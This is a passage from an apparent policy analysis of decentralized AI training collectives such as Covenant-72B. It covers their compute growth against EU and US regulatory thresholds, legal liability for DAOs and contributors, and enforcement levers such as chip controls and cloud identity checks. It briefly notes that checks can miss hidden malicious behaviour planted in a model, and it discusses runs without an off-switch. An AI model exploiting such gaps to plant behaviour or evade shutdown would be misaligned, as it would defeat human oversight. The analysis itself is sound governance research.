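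The Commission's hardware formula gives a similar result for 10²⁵ FLOP. Its examples assume that an H100 runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, 2,300 H100s would take about 100 days. Covenant-72B's training therefore ran at about the same speed per B200 as the Commission assumes for the older H100, so a better-tuned run might need fewer machines than the table shows.

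Epoch AI estimates the same network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would make the threshold seem much closer. At that speed, the network would have finished Covenant-72B in about six days, but the training took at least 91. In 91 days at that speed, the network would have done 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 70 percent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Epoch AI does not explain how it got the figure, but it probably used the GPUs' peak speed. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 24.4 peers with eight B200s each would have a combined peak of 8.8 × 10¹⁷. If it did use peak speed, the finished run's average of 6 × 10¹⁶ is the better guide to how soon a collective could reach a threshold.

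Communication would get harder with 290 peers. In Covenant-72B, every peer downloads every selected update, and each update is about 2 gigabytes. With 290 updates, a peer would download about 580 gigabytes per round, which takes over two and a half hours at 500 megabits per second. A central server could average the updates first and send out one result, but the run would then depend on whoever controlled the server. The run could instead keep to 20 peers with about 115 B200s each, and the contributors would then be firms with small data centers.

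The other is quality, which falls as participants are added. Epoch AI's extrapolation implies that 290 participants would waste about two-thirds of their compute, so a collective that used 10²⁵ FLOP would get a model about as good as one trained centrally with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This may be too pessimistic. The same extrapolation predicts that Covenant-72B's roughly 17 participants would waste about 40 percent of their compute, but the model did about as well as centralized models trained with similar compute. The laws count the operations a developer performs, whether or not they are efficient, so a collective could cross a threshold with a model weaker than those the threshold was meant to cover.

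Neither difficulty makes a larger run impossible. Rahman (2026) concluded from simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training spread over many small sites with slow connections could exceed all the main thresholds, though the cost rises steeply with scale.

Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would have let a run like INTELLECT-1 train a model eight times as large, and that communicating while the GPUs keep computing would allow a further doubling. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, so compute grows with the square of the size. These two changes would therefore allow 64 times and then four times as much compute, raising INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

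Covenant-72B tested part of this prediction. Its model was about seven times as large as INTELLECT-1's, as Epoch AI had thought possible, but training it used only eight times as much compute, rather than about 50 times. The team trained it on about the same amount of text as the smaller model, and even that took longer than planned because turnout was low. The number of contributors limited the size of the run more than the speed of their connections did.

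### When a collective might get there

The dates below extrapolate from Covenant-72B in March 2026 at two past growth rates, and are not forecasts. The faster rate is Epoch AI's figure for decentralized training since 2020. The slower rate is its figure for the leading companies, which is also roughly how fast the largest collective run grew between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

| Growth in the largest run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
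|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times a year | June 2026 | March 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 5 times a year | Late summer 2026 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

The dates for 10²⁴ in both rows have already passed, but no collective is known to have finished a run of that size by early October 2026. If growth resumed in October from the size of Covenant-72B, a collective would reach 10²⁵ in October 2027 at the faster rate and around August 2028 at the slower one. It would reach 10²⁶ in mid-2028 at the faster rate and early 2030 at the slower one. The slower rate seems the better guide, though even that assumes somebody is about to start a much larger run.

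The thresholds may also move before collectives reach them. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure to keep up with the state of the art, and a California Assembly committee analysis says the state's Department of Technology may advise lawmakers to redefine which developers SB 53 covers. If governments raised the thresholds as fast as the leading companies' compute grows, collectives whose compute grows fivefold a year would never catch up. If governments lowered the thresholds because better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, existing collectives could be covered without training anything larger. Epoch AI thinks collectives are unlikely to match the leading companies' scale this decade, but they don't need to do so to cross a fixed threshold.

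### Volunteers and miners as upper limits

Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to judge how much computing power a collective could gather. One of them, Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about as much as 600 Covenant-72B peers. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a fifth of the US threshold.

This limit is generous because it assumes that volunteers keep the network at its peak for 100 days and that training could use their machines as well as protein simulation did. A run on home graphics cards would have to split the model between them, as Pluralis does. Its Node0 run got 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP from more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. At the same amount per GPU, the 280,000 GPUs that Folding@home had at its peak would provide about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The comparison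 is crude, since many Node0 contributors probably stayed only briefly and a longer run would get more from each card. But it suggests that a volunteer network as large as Folding@home could fall well short of 10²⁵ FLOP.

People lent their computers to Folding@home to help find new drugs, but it is unclear whether as many would pay for electricity to help train a startup's language model.

The other comparison is Bitcoin. Epoch AI values its miners' equipment at about $30 billion, based on an industry estimate of $30 million per unit of mining capacity and the roughly 940 units then in use. The same money would buy an AI data center that uses about a gigawatt of power and could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 30 times the American threshold. Bitcoin's mining chips cannot train AI models, so the comparison only indicates how much strangers might spend on equipment for a crypto network that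 pays them.

Epoch AI concludes from these examples that collectives could train models with 50 to 5,000 times the compute they had used by 2025, and that the current growth could last three to six years. These ranges don't match well. If compute grew 20 times a year, a collective would reach 50 times the compute in 1.3 years and 5,000 times in 2.8. Three to six years is closer to the time needed at the slower rate of five times a year.

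### Who would pay

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the 2,300 GPUs for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $72 million, and the 23,000 for 10²⁶ about $720 million. B200s cost more, and servers and cables would add to the total. Contributors would keep the GPUs after the run, though. If a GPU lasts four years, a 100-day run uses up 7 percent of its price, or about $5 million for the smaller run and $50 million for the larger, before electricity and hosting.

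Enough hardware exists for such a run. Epoch AI counts AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s worldwide, and thinks a significant fraction could be idle for long periods. Even 23,000 B200s would be well under 1 percent of that total. The difficulty is persuading owners to commit their machines to one run for months.

The companies behind the collectives could pay for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, since Prime Intellect and Nous Research each raised more than $72 million in their latest funding rounds. But a company with that much money can use a single cluster, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3, which is simpler to manage and wastes less compute. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid training over the internet for the same reason.

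A collective makes financial sense mainly when contributors charge less than a cloud company would, either because their GPUs are idle or because they accept tokens that they hope will rise in value. Tokens have paid for one run of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but they are an unreliable way to pay for a much larger one. Subnet 3's tokens were worth about $100 million in total when Covenant-72B was trained, and the project could not have turned that into cash without driving down the price. All of Bittensor's TAO was worth only about 7 percent as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment. Contributors who rent servers to earn the token would also have good reason to stop if its price fell as it did after Covenant AI left.

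A collective could also earn money from the finished model. Giving away the weights, as Covenant AI did, makes that difficult, since anyone can run the model without paying. Pluralis plans to prevent contributors from obtaining the complete weights, which would avoid this problem, but Pluralis's largest run so far used only about 1/370 of the compute set as the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

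## Who could be held legally responsible

European law places the duties triggered by a compute threshold on whoever develops a model and releases it, while California and New York place them on whoever trains a model or starts its training. These definitions are fairly easy to apply to the best-known collective runs, because one organization did nearly all of this work. They would be harder to apply to a run that token holders start by vote, with no company behind it, but American courts have already let lawsuits proceed against groups of that kind and some of their members.

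### Providers in the EU

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority "or other body" that builds a general-purpose model, or has one built, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". This applies even if the model is free. A group can probably meet this definition without registering as a company, because "other body" seems to cover more than legal persons. But the Act counts a model as on the market only if somebody supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, so hobbyists who train a model and give it away might fall outside the definition.

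The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give examples of who counts as a model's provider. The example closest to a collective is a consortium that has different people or organizations develop a model for it and then releases the model. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself might be, and the Commission wants to assess each case separately. A website that hosts the model's file is not the provider, so Hugging Face does not become responsible for models that collectives upload there.

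The rules apply to providers anywhere in the world, but a developer outside the EU can avoid them by clearly ruling out distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider. A collective could pass its duties on to its European customers this way, but it would have to give up the permissive licenses that most of these projects favor, since they allow use everywhere.

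Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A collective with hardly any revenue could therefore face a fine of millions of euros.

### Frontier developers in California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds that this person must have used, or intend to use, more compute than the threshold. The definition doesn't require the developer to own the hardware, so a company that starts a run on other people's GPUs can meet it. Because intending to use that much compute is enough, the definition can apply before the run has used much of it.

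Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, including a way for people to contact it. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a big company could not avoid these duties by running a collective through a small subsidiary. People who lend their GPUs would not normally be affiliates, because affiliation depends on control.

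SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. A startup or a DAO that trained a model above the threshold would have the basic duties but face no civil penalty under the law for ignoring them. California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies. They noted in the law that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, which may require further legislation.

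New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an overhauled version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition of a frontier developer and the same revenue test as California's law. Its main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply only to large developers. The revenue test replaced one based on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the old test, a collective that used enough compute might have counted as large however little it earned.

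SB 53 does not define "person" in its AI chapter, but New York's law defines it to include individuals, companies, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert". An unregistered collective fits that last phrase much better than it fits the usual idea of a developer.

New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement naming their main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. A regulator dealing with a collective would want this information, but the requirement covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which are already the easiest to find.

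### The open-source exemption and token rewards

The EU exempts providers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Providers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

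The Act's exemption for open models ends if the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider then has the same duties as the provider of a closed model, including the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. A collective outside the EU therefore needs a representative only if its open model poses a systemic risk.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The license must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. A license doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires users with a large audience to ask for separate permission. Covenant-72B's Apache license should qualify. Pluralis's proposed business model would not qualify, because nobody outside the network could obtain the complete weights.

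The provider also must not monetize the model. According to the European Commission, monetization includes charging for commercial use, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on a website that charges or shows advertisements. Collecting users' personal data usually counts too. Selling optional extras does not, as long as the model itself stays free to use.

The guidelines do not mention crypto tokens. Token rewards for training a model are probably not monetization, because the test concerns what people must give in return for the model. The Bittensor protocol paid Covenant-72B's contributors, for example, but anyone could download the finished model for free. The answer would change if people had to buy or spend a token to use the model. The answer is less clear if a project's founders hold many tokens and give away a model partly to raise the token's price. The Commission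 counts some strategies other than charging a price as monetization, but its examples all involve something that users must pay, watch or hand over.

Tokens may matter more for whether the Act applies at all. Volunteers who train a model in their spare time can argue that they are not engaged in a commercial activity. That argument would be harder to make for a project that pays contributors in tradable tokens and whose organizers profit when the tokens rise in value, even if the model is free.

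### Applying the definitions to each participant

The table applies the definitions to the people and organizations involved in a typical run, assuming the run is large enough for each law to apply.

| Role | Provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the training software | No, unless the author also has a model trained and releases it | No, unless the author also starts a run |
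| Whoever starts the run | Yes, if the model comes out under their name | Yes |
| Validator | Unlikely, since it does part of the work for somebody else | Unlikely |
| GPU contributor | Unlikely, for the same reason | Not alone, but possibly as part of a group in New York |
| Token holder | Not for holding tokens, but a body of voters might be | Possibly, if the holder voted to start the run |
| Blockchain foundation | No, unless it coordinates the run | No, unless it starts the run |
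| Publisher of the weights | Yes, if it developed the model or had it developed | Not for publishing alone |

GPU contributors have trained part of a model, but the American definition also requires that a person used or intended to use more than the threshold amount of compute. If about 2,900 peers shared a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally, each would supply only about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, far below the threshold. In New York, an authority could argue that all the peers were one group acting in concert. Contributors who had never met and were only running the same program could reply that they did not act together in any meaningful way.

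Validators have more influence than GPU contributors because they decide which updates enter the model. In Covenant-72B, however, Covenant AI chose the model and designed the test that validators applied. A validator that rewrote the test during a run to change what the model learned would look more like a developer.

These definitions are unlikely to cover developers just for writing training software. Pluralis has published its code, and if strangers used it to train a model, that alone would not make Pluralis the provider. Blockchain foundations are in a similar position. Bittensor's triumvirate could have paused the chain that Covenant AI's run depended on, but none of the definitions covers someone merely for being able to stop a run.

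Publishing the weights matters most in the EU, but it could be hard to tell who counts as the provider. In the case of Consilience, Nous Research chose and trained the model, but a separate Psyche Foundation reportedly published it. If Nous Research developed the model for the foundation, which then released it under its own name, the foundation would be the provider. If the foundation only uploaded the file for Nous Research, Nous Research would be the provider. Which case applies depends on agreements between the two that outsiders may never see.

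### Covenant-72B as it happened

Covenant-72B is large enough for the Commission to treat it as a general-purpose model, and it came out after the EU's rules for such models took effect. Covenant AI wrote the software, chose the architecture and data, started the run and released the model. This makes it the coordinator in the Commission's example, and the at least 70 peers are the individuals and organizations who did the work. Anyone could join the run, but the definition of a provider does not depend on how the coordinator finds contributors.

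Covenant AI would have difficulty arguing that it did not supply the model commercially, because it owned a Bittensor subnet that received tokens for the work, and the total value of the subnet's tokens rose fivefold. If that argument failed, Covenant AI would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, as an open-source provider. Lidin and colleagues describe the data in their report, which would help with the summary, but the EU's AI Office expects providers to use its own template.

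If Covenant AI is a registered company, the company is the provider. If it were only a name that a team used, the Commission could treat the team as an "other body" or approach its founder, Sam Dare, directly. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, but this did not change who could be held responsible, because a provider's duties cover the whole life of the model.

The American laws would not have applied to a run of this size.

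### A run started by token vote

Suppose an anonymous developer proposes that a DAO train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public text, which would take 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Of the 2,000 people who hold the DAO's governance tokens, 200 vote in favor and 100 against. A smart contract then fixes the training settings, pays for the GPUs and records which updates the validators accept. When training ends, a contributor uploads the weights under the DAO's name. Nobody has registered the DAO as a legal entity, and the developer has disappeared.

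Under the EU's rules, the Commission would look for a coordinator. The best candidate is the anonymous developer, who chose the model and the data but had no power over the run after the vote. If that person cannot be found, the Commission could instead treat the DAO as the provider, which would fit because the DAO had the model developed and released it under its own name. The Commission could then fine the DAO, but whether its members would have to pay would probably depend on each country's law on unregistered groups.

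The American laws could apply only if the run were more than 200 times as large. In that case, the 200 people who voted in favor would have "initiated the training" in an ordinary sense, and New York could treat them as a group acting in concert. However, it could fine them under its main penalty provision only if the group's revenue exceeded $500 million. California would have to establish that an unregistered DAO is a "person" before applying its law.

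In theory, the statutes therefore make the DAO responsible. But a DAO with no legal form and an empty treasury cannot pay, and it has no director an authority can write to. Its creditors would seek payment from its members, and three American cases give some idea of what would happen to those members.

### How courts have treated unregistered groups

The cases concerned crypto projects, not AI. None of the projects had a registered legal form, and all governed their software through token votes. Plaintiffs sued the project in every case and some of the people behind it in two.

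| Case | Stage | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC v. Ooki DAO | Default judgment, June 2023 | The DAO alone | The DAO is a "person" and must pay $643,542 |
| Sarcuni v. bZx DAO | Motion to dismiss, March 2023 | The DAO, its founders, investors and related companies | The plaintiffs plausibly alleged a partnership, and part of the case continued |
| Samuels v. Lido DAO | Motion to dismiss, November 2024 | The DAO and venture capital firms | The plaintiff plausibly alleged a partnership, and three of the firms stayed in the case |

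Ooki DAO was previously called bZx DAO. A company, bZeroX, ran a crypto trading protocol from 2019 to 2021, then handed control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading in the United States, accused the founders of making the transfer to put the protocol beyond regulators' reach. The company and its two founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO separately.

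The CFTC had nobody to hand its court papers to, so it delivered them through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in the DAO's online forum. The judge accepted this after hearing objections from outside groups. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains that he relied on the CFTC's allegation that the DAO was an unincorporated association under California law, a group of people pursuing a common purpose without a charter.

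In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment, accepting the plaintiff's factual claims because the DAO never appeared in court to contest them. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 8715-23* (2023), the court held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, banned it from trading and ordered web hosts to take its site offline. The regulator called the decision precedent-setting. The case shows that a group without a legal form can lose in federal court, but no opposing lawyer tested the reasoning at the final stage.

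In Sarcuni v. bZx DAO, users sued after they lost money when a thief tricked one of the project's developers with a phishing message. They argued that the project had a duty to keep their deposits secure and to supervise its developers. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* reports that they also argued every defendant was a general partner in the DAO and so liable for the whole loss. The judge let part of the case continue. He found that the users had adequately alleged a partnership, but did not decide whether one existed or whether anyone had been negligent.

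Lido DAO runs a service that lets people earn rewards on their cryptocurrency. Andrew Samuels bought its tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued, claiming that the project had sold unregistered securities. One argument for dismissal was that Lido was only software and could not be sued, according to midpage's summary of the case. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument and found that Samuels had adequately alleged a partnership. The judge also relied on the Ooki case to find that Lido could be sued even if it was not a partnership, according to *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?*, a blog post on California corporate law.

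Samuels had also sued several of Lido's investors. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that the judge kept Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case chiefly because of the allegation that they had "meaningfully participated" in governance. He dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not show the same involvement.

The cases differ on who belongs to the group. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the CFTC's view that people join the association once they vote with their tokens. In the hypothetical collective, this would include all 300 voters, even the 100 who opposed the run, but not the 1,700 who did not vote. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, objected to this distinction when the agency brought the case. Under the Lido approach, liability would depend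 mainly on how much each holder had taken part, so a firm that wrote proposals and lobbied for them would be at greater risk than someone who voted once.

### Why members may be liable as partners

In California, as in most American states, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they don't intend to and never sign or register anything. The rule is very old and mostly affects people who start a shop together informally. Partners share control and profits, and in return each can be personally liable for all the partnership's debts.

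If somebody won a $2 million judgment against the hypothetical collective and a court found that it was a partnership, the $500,000 in its treasury would be used first. The creditor could then demand the remaining $1.5 million from any single partner, so a voter with $200 in tokens could owe as much as an investment fund with $5 million in tokens. A partner who paid could try to recover a share from the others, if they could be found.

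A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, warns that people who buy tokens later could take on almost unlimited liability for the DAO's earlier actions. California's partnership statute reduces this risk, because new partners are not personally liable for debts the partnership incurred before they joined. They could still lose the value of their stake and would be exposed to later debts.

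Whether a training collective would count as a partnership is uncertain. Lido and bZx were businesses that charged fees, and token holders had some say over the money. A collective that sells access to its model and lets token holders decide how to spend the proceeds looks much more like a business for profit than one that gives its model away and has no income. GPU contributors would have a good defense in either case, because accepting payment for work does not by itself make somebody a co-owner.

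### Legal wrappers

A group can avoid much of this risk by registering as a legal entity, which crypto lawyers call a wrapper. The entity signs contracts, owns property and owes the debts. A Wyoming law that took effect in July 2024 created a type of entity specifically for DAOs, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). A DUNA needs at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose. It can sue and be sued in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members.

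A DUNA can run a business and pay people reasonable amounts for their work, but it has to use its profits for its nonprofit purpose and cannot pay them out as dividends. A training collective could therefore pay its GPU contributors and validators but could not share profits from the model among token holders. That would suit a group that publishes open weights but would be awkward for one that promised its investors a return.

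California has not created a legal form like Wyoming's DUNA, and a bill to do so, AB 1229, died in the legislature. If a DUNA's members live in other states or countries, courts there would probably respect its separate legal status, but they have had little opportunity to rule on this.

A legal wrapper gives regulators an entity with a name and an address, which can be the provider under the EU AI Act or a frontier developer under the American laws. But it also protects the members' money, so an authority that fined a DUNA with an empty treasury would usually collect nothing. Members remain liable for harm they cause through their own wrongdoing, so the DUNA would not protect an organizer who knowingly trained a model to help criminals.

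### Liability for harm

A person harmed by a model would rely mostly on general liability law rather than on AI rules. California's SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York's law gives individuals no right to sue over violations. Both laws preserve existing rights to compensation, including the right to sue for negligence.

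To win a negligence case, the victim would have to show that the collective owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. The users in Sarcuni made this kind of argument about the security of their deposits. Someone harmed by a model's hidden malicious behavior could argue that the danger was foreseeable because the organizers knew their checks might miss it, citing Lidin and colleagues' admission that the Gauntlet can miss misbehavior. Tracing the behavior to a particular contributor would be much harder once the updates had been averaged. Courts would also have to decide how responsible the organizers are for a model that someone else altered.

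Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, victims can claim compensation without proving carelessness if a defective product causes death or injury, damages their private property or destroys their private data. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Covenant-72B was released too early to be covered, but a substantially modified version released after that date could be.

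The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for the software's defects, so a victim might have a claim against the company that sold a chatbot even if they have none against the volunteers who trained the model. A collective funded by tokens could lose the exemption if a court considered its work commercial, even if it published the weights for free.

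The directive defines a manufacturer as a natural or legal person and, unlike the AI Act, does not include any "other body". Someone harmed by an unregistered DAO's model would probably have to identify the people or companies behind it. If several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

### Whether responsibility disappears or spreads

The argument that responsibility disappears is that no participant can do what a regulator would want a responsible party to do. In the peer-to-peer networks that Kryś and colleagues warn about, the machines check each other's work by cryptographic proof and replace machines that fail. Each contributor sees a small part of the run and can leave without ending it. Nobody can promise that the model will pass a safety test, because nobody controls what it learns. Contributors may be anonymous and live in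 dozens of countries, and many may have broken no law in their own country.

The opposing argument is that a group can rarely escape legal responsibility by dividing up the work. The EU's definition covers a body that has a model developed for it, New York's covers people acting in concert, and partnership law can make each member liable for everything. Active members of an unregistered collective that trains a model may risk their savings, while shareholders of a company that does the same usually risk only what they invested. In the Lido case, the lack of a company gave the plaintiff more people to sue, including some of the best-funded investors in the industry.

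This reply is convincing about compensation, at least when some members have money and live where a court can reach them. The evidence is still thin, since the rulings on partnership came before any trial and the Ooki DAO never defended itself at the final stage. Spreading liability could also make a cautious member who votes against a dangerous run easier to sue than the anonymous developer who proposed it. Rules that penalize voting would encourage members to leave decisions to whoever is least afraid of being caught.

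Shared liability works less well for duties that somebody has to carry out. New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the EU requires providers of the riskiest models to test them and keep them secure. Three hundred voters who share a debt would still have to appoint someone to do these tasks. If a company is behind the training run, it can do them. Without one, a court might hold many people liable after an accident even though none of them had the knowledge or access needed to prevent it.

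## What authorities could do about a run with no operator

Authorities can usually follow a collective's training run on its public dashboard, and the Bittensor blockchain also shows which peers took part and what they earned. Much of the research on enforcing compute rules is about finding training that somebody wants to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers can recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, provided the data center cooperates. A regulator dealing with a collective needs such tools less than it needs to know whom to give orders to and what to switch off.

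An order to the company behind each run so far would probably have been enough to stop it. Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-2, for example, depended on machines that their organizers ran. A run would be harder to stop if its organizers had disappeared and contributors kept running the software. No large run is known to have reached that point.

### Stopping a run and recalling a model

Kryś and colleagues call the ability to halt the training or use of a dangerous model "shutdownability". They worry that a true peer-to-peer network would have no off-switch. Halting a run in progress is a different problem from halting the use of weights already published.

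An authority could slow a run in progress by stopping only some of the people who supply its computers. With four peers a round instead of about 17, Covenant-72B would have taken more than a year instead of three months. But if the subnet's total rewards stayed the same, each remaining peer would earn more, and the higher pay would attract new peers. Pressure on individual contributors is therefore unlikely to work for long while the payments continue.

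Halting a run also leaves the unfinished model in existence. Any Covenant-72B peer could have used its copy or resumed training later. A run using Pluralis's design would be easier to stop for good, because if all the holders of one slice of the model left and nobody had saved a copy of that slice, the rest would be useless.

Published weights remain usable without any contributors. Hugging Face could delete a model's page, but it could not delete the copies people had downloaded. Kryś and colleagues argue that publication still doesn't let everyone use a model, because running it for many users takes specialized hardware that is mostly in data centers, where authorities can intervene. This argument is stronger for large models than for small ones. At 16 bits per parameter, Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes, too much for six 24-gigabyte gaming cards. INTELLECT-1 takes up 20 gigabytes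 and fits on one. Developers are working on peer-to-peer networks for running models, which could make data centers unnecessary for large models too.

In the EU, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. For an open model, that could remove the official copy and discourage companies from building products on it, but would not affect private copies. The United States no longer has an export control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of some very large models, but not weights that were already public. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally removed this control in November 2026.

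### Chips

A government that cannot order a run to stop could act on the services the run depends on. The United States has often used its power over chips. Since October 2022, it has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for buyers with their headquarters or parent company in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

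Export controls limit future sales, but they don't restrict sales within the United States and do little about GPUs that contributors already own. Covenant-72B needed only about 135 GPUs at a time. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world. Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to matter, because training over slow connections doesn't reduce the computing needed. They suggest that governments also look at the memory speed of GPUs and the networking equipment inside servers.

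These controls mostly burden people who have nothing to do with collectives. A Brazilian university that wants a server for medical research now has to wait for its supplier to get a license. A meter or off-switch built into the chips would be more precise, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough chips would have them four years after that.

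### Cloud companies

Cloud companies often have information about contributors that a collective's organizers lack. The Bittensor blockchain identifies peers by number, but a company that rents a GPU server to one of them has the customer's payment details. Cloud companies also record the type of chips and the hours used, and Ansari considers these records usable for oversight today. However, each company can see only its own customers, and none can see hardware that contributors own.

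American law does not yet require general identity checks on cloud customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule based partly on emergency economic powers (Justia, 2024). According to the National Law Review, it would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify customers and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the department cut off certain foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version is known to have followed. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025, but he had signed the other himself in 2021. The revoked order led only to the proposal, although Ansari describes it as having imposed identity checks.

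If the Commerce Department adopted the rule, foreign contributors who rent from American companies would have to identify themselves. So would every other foreign customer of those companies, including those who rent a server to host a small website.

The November 2026 export rule is the closest thing to identity checks now in force. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on chips. A data center needs a license if it uses controlled chips to provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For Nvidia's B200, this gives:

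4,500 × 8 = 36,000 units per GPU

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 GPUs

In an average round, Covenant-72B had 24.4 active peers with about 195 B200s between them, so the whole run would have been below the threshold. A run that reached the EU's systemic-risk threshold in 100 days would need about 2,300 B200s, which is far above the first threshold. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and copy data as a single system. BIS could argue that a collective's peers do this, though the definition fits a company with several sites better.

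The number of GPUs matters only if the computing is for a restricted company, so a run for a Chinese company could need a license, but a run for an American startup or for no company would not. Data center operators worldwide now have to identify their customers' parent companies. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that they should ask whether an intermediary is training models for a restricted company. That question could apply to platforms that gather GPUs from many owners.

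The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was outside its export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to regulate it.

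### Storage, model hosts and payments

Covenant-72B's peers posted the locations of their Cloudflare storage accounts on the blockchain, so an authority could have given Cloudflare a list of the about two dozen active accounts. Closing them would have interrupted the run with hardly any effect on other customers, while blocking all of Cloudflare would disrupt a large share of the world's websites.

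The authority would still need legal grounds. In the EU, courts and national authorities can order hosting companies to remove illegal content, but a model's weights are not illegal in themselves. In the Ooki DAO case, the order to web hosts came only after the court had found that the project broke trading law. No authority is known to have used such powers against a training collective. Hosts can also act without an order, as Hugging Face did in 2022 when it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board. In 2026, the US Supreme Court found that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for providing a service that some customers used for music piracy (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026). Threatening American companies with lawsuits over their customers' conduct has become less effective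 since that ruling.

Crypto exchanges need licenses or registration in the United States and the EU, and they have to check customers' identities and obey sanctions. If authorities stopped them from trading TAO, contributors would have trouble turning their rewards into money to pay for servers. But TAO also pays participants in more than a hundred subnets, most of which had no part in the run. A trading ban would probably cost TAO holders more than they lost when the price fell after Covenant AI left.

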